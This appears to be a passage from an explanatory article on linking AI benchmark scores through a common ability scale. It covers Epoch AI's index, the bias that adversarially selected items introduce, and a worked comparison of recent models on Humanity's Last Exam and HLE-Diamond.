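Results for individual items are often unavailable, but developers publish total scores for many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to these totals. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

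Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the index that grew out of this work, which the group updates as new scores appear. The personal website *LLM benchmarks* says that the index combines 37 benchmarks and sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Models in that site's own collection have scores on only 4 to 21 of the benchmarks, with a median of 8, so some of the links rest on few scores. Epoch AI's companion post, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calls the work an early attempt and says that Google DeepMind funded it and took part.

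There is some evidence against putting everything on one scale. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with a single ability scale for all six of their benchmarks than with a separate scale for each. A single number can't show that a model has improved at mathematics but got worse at inference, which is the kind of change fixed test sets are meant to reveal.

A common scale also doesn't guarantee that equal differences in score mean equal progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a critical essay, argues that measures of AI capability lack the even intervals of a thermometer, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be as much improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. The scale is safer to use for ranking models and predicting their scores.

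Adversarial NLI is one of the benchmarks in the index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the group first rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With three labels, correcting for chance turns an accuracy of 50% into 25%. A target model that scores 20% on its own round would get −20%, but no combination of ability and difficulty in these formulas can produce a negative score. Since even a very weak model should do no worse than guessing, a score clearly below chance is a sign that the items are unusually hard for that particular model.

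### Items that are hard for only one model

The Rasch model gives each item one difficulty for everybody. Adversarial selection undermines this assumption because it favours items on which the target does worse than its ability would predict. A term γ for the extra difficulty that an item has for one model makes the problem visible:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β − γ))

For ordinary items, γ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averages out over a test. But for items that fooled the target, the target's γ is mostly positive.

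An invented example shows how this can ruin a link. A target model has an ability of 1.5, and a new round has an average difficulty of 0. Other models with the same ability get 82% of the items right, but for the target γ is 2, and it gets only 38%. If the target is the only model that took both the old and the new round, a researcher who relies on its ability from the old round will conclude that the new items have a difficulty of 2.0. If retraining then removes the target's special weaknesses without making it any better in general, it will score 82% on the new round. The researcher will put its ability at 3.5, so it will seem to have gained two logits in general ability.

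Researchers can check for this by estimating the difficulties without the target and using them to predict its score. In the example, the prediction would be 82% and the actual score 38%, far too large a gap to be luck on a test of several hundred items. The target has to answer the items again for this check, because a chat model can give different answers to the same question. If it fails an item half the time, counting only the failed attempt that got the item into the test would make it look worse than it is. This is a good reason for repeated attempts, like the 40 that Wang and colleagues use.

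Other models in the target's family may also share the weakness. Researchers can test this by estimating each item's difficulty once from models in that family and once from unrelated models, then aligning the two scales with neutral anchors. If the adversarial items are consistently harder for the family, they should not serve as anchors for comparing it with other models. Another check, which Wang and colleagues include, is to leave out one reference model at a time and see how much the difficulty estimates change.

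An item has low discrimination if strong models fail it as often as weak ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that many such items had wrong labels, so someone should read each one before deciding whether the item is flawed or the models are wrong.

A mixed panel reduces the error. If the target is one of nine reference models and γ is 2 for it alone, the average difficulty is too high by about 2/9, or 0.2 logits, instead of 2. Leaving the target out removes the error. Wang and colleagues' filter would also drop the most extreme of these items, which one model always fails and the other eight always pass, because no model's pass rate on them is between 20% and 80%. However, averaging only reduces the error from weaknesses that the panel members do not share. Nine models trained on much the same data, or on one another's answers, may all fail items that a different kind of model would find easy.

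Choosing items with a panel also still puts the panel at a disadvantage. For one physics benchmark, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems out of 70 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt, leaving a harder set of 40. If one of those seven scored 60% on the 40, its original score on all 70 would be

(30 × 100% + 40 × 60%) / 70 = 77%

A model outside the seven might have failed some of the 30, so 77% is only its maximum score. The two models would tie on the hard set even if that model were worse overall. Artificial Analysis mostly avoids this because it still runs every model on all 70 problems, so it can compare them on the full set.

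### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of difficult academic questions, and its refined version, HLE-Diamond, show what happens without a proper link. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, explains that models had passed 90% on older tests such as MMLU. Phan and colleagues rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, and kept multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse than chance. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds.

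HLE had only one adversarial round, which filtered questions against several models at once. Those models score near zero by design, so comparing their scores with today's overstates progress to some extent. The bias should be smaller when comparing current models, none of which were used in the filtering, though some may have inherited weaknesses from predecessors that were.

The questions have changed too. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a version with 2,700 questions, while the final one has 2,500. Scale AI, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety, used AI search tools to flag questions whose answers might be online. It then removed those whose answers people could easily find and replaced some of them from a reserve. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

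Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond without tools in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools in November. These two scores alone don't show which model is better. Under Fable 5.2's conditions, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 78% and been ahead if HLE-Diamond without tools were ten points harder than HLE with tools, or about 58% and been far behind if it were ten points easier.

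Tools such as web search can also affect scores considerably. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% with them, according to its model card. Scores with tools also depend on the rules against cheating. In that test, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE and marked answers wrong if the model had looked them up. The graders differed as well. Artificial Analysis says that even its own HLE scores, from 2,158 text-only questions, are not directly comparable with its HLE-Diamond scores, which include 272 questions with images.

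Three other models have scores under both sets of conditions.

| Model | HLE with tools (Anthropic) | HLE-Diamond, no tools (Artificial Analysis) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2 | not given | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7 | 68 | +0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6 | 60 | −5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 64 | +6.8 |

The two tests are not interchangeable. Opus 5.5 scores almost the same on both, but one of the other two models falls by nearly six points and the other rises by nearly seven, reversing their order. Fitting a single shift in logits to the three models puts Fable 5.2 at about 75% on HLE-Diamond. This prediction is very rough, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 92%, because it rests on only three models whose shifts differ widely.

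The shared model does allow one sound comparison. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 6.5 points on HLE with tools. If both answered all 2,500 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points even without pairing, so chance is very unlikely to explain the lead. The result is weak evidence of how the two models would compare without tools. On HLE-Diamond, for example, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on reasoning, but Opus 5.5 scores 58% on knowledge against GPT-6 Astra's 50%, and knowledge is the half where web search would probably help most.

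The simplest way to compare the two models on HLE-Diamond would be to run Fable 5.2 on it without tools and with the same grader. Alternatively, questions that appear unchanged in both versions could serve as anchors, if testers published the results for each question and used the same tools and grader for both models. Corrected questions could not serve as anchors, because a higher score on them might come from the correction rather than from a more able model.
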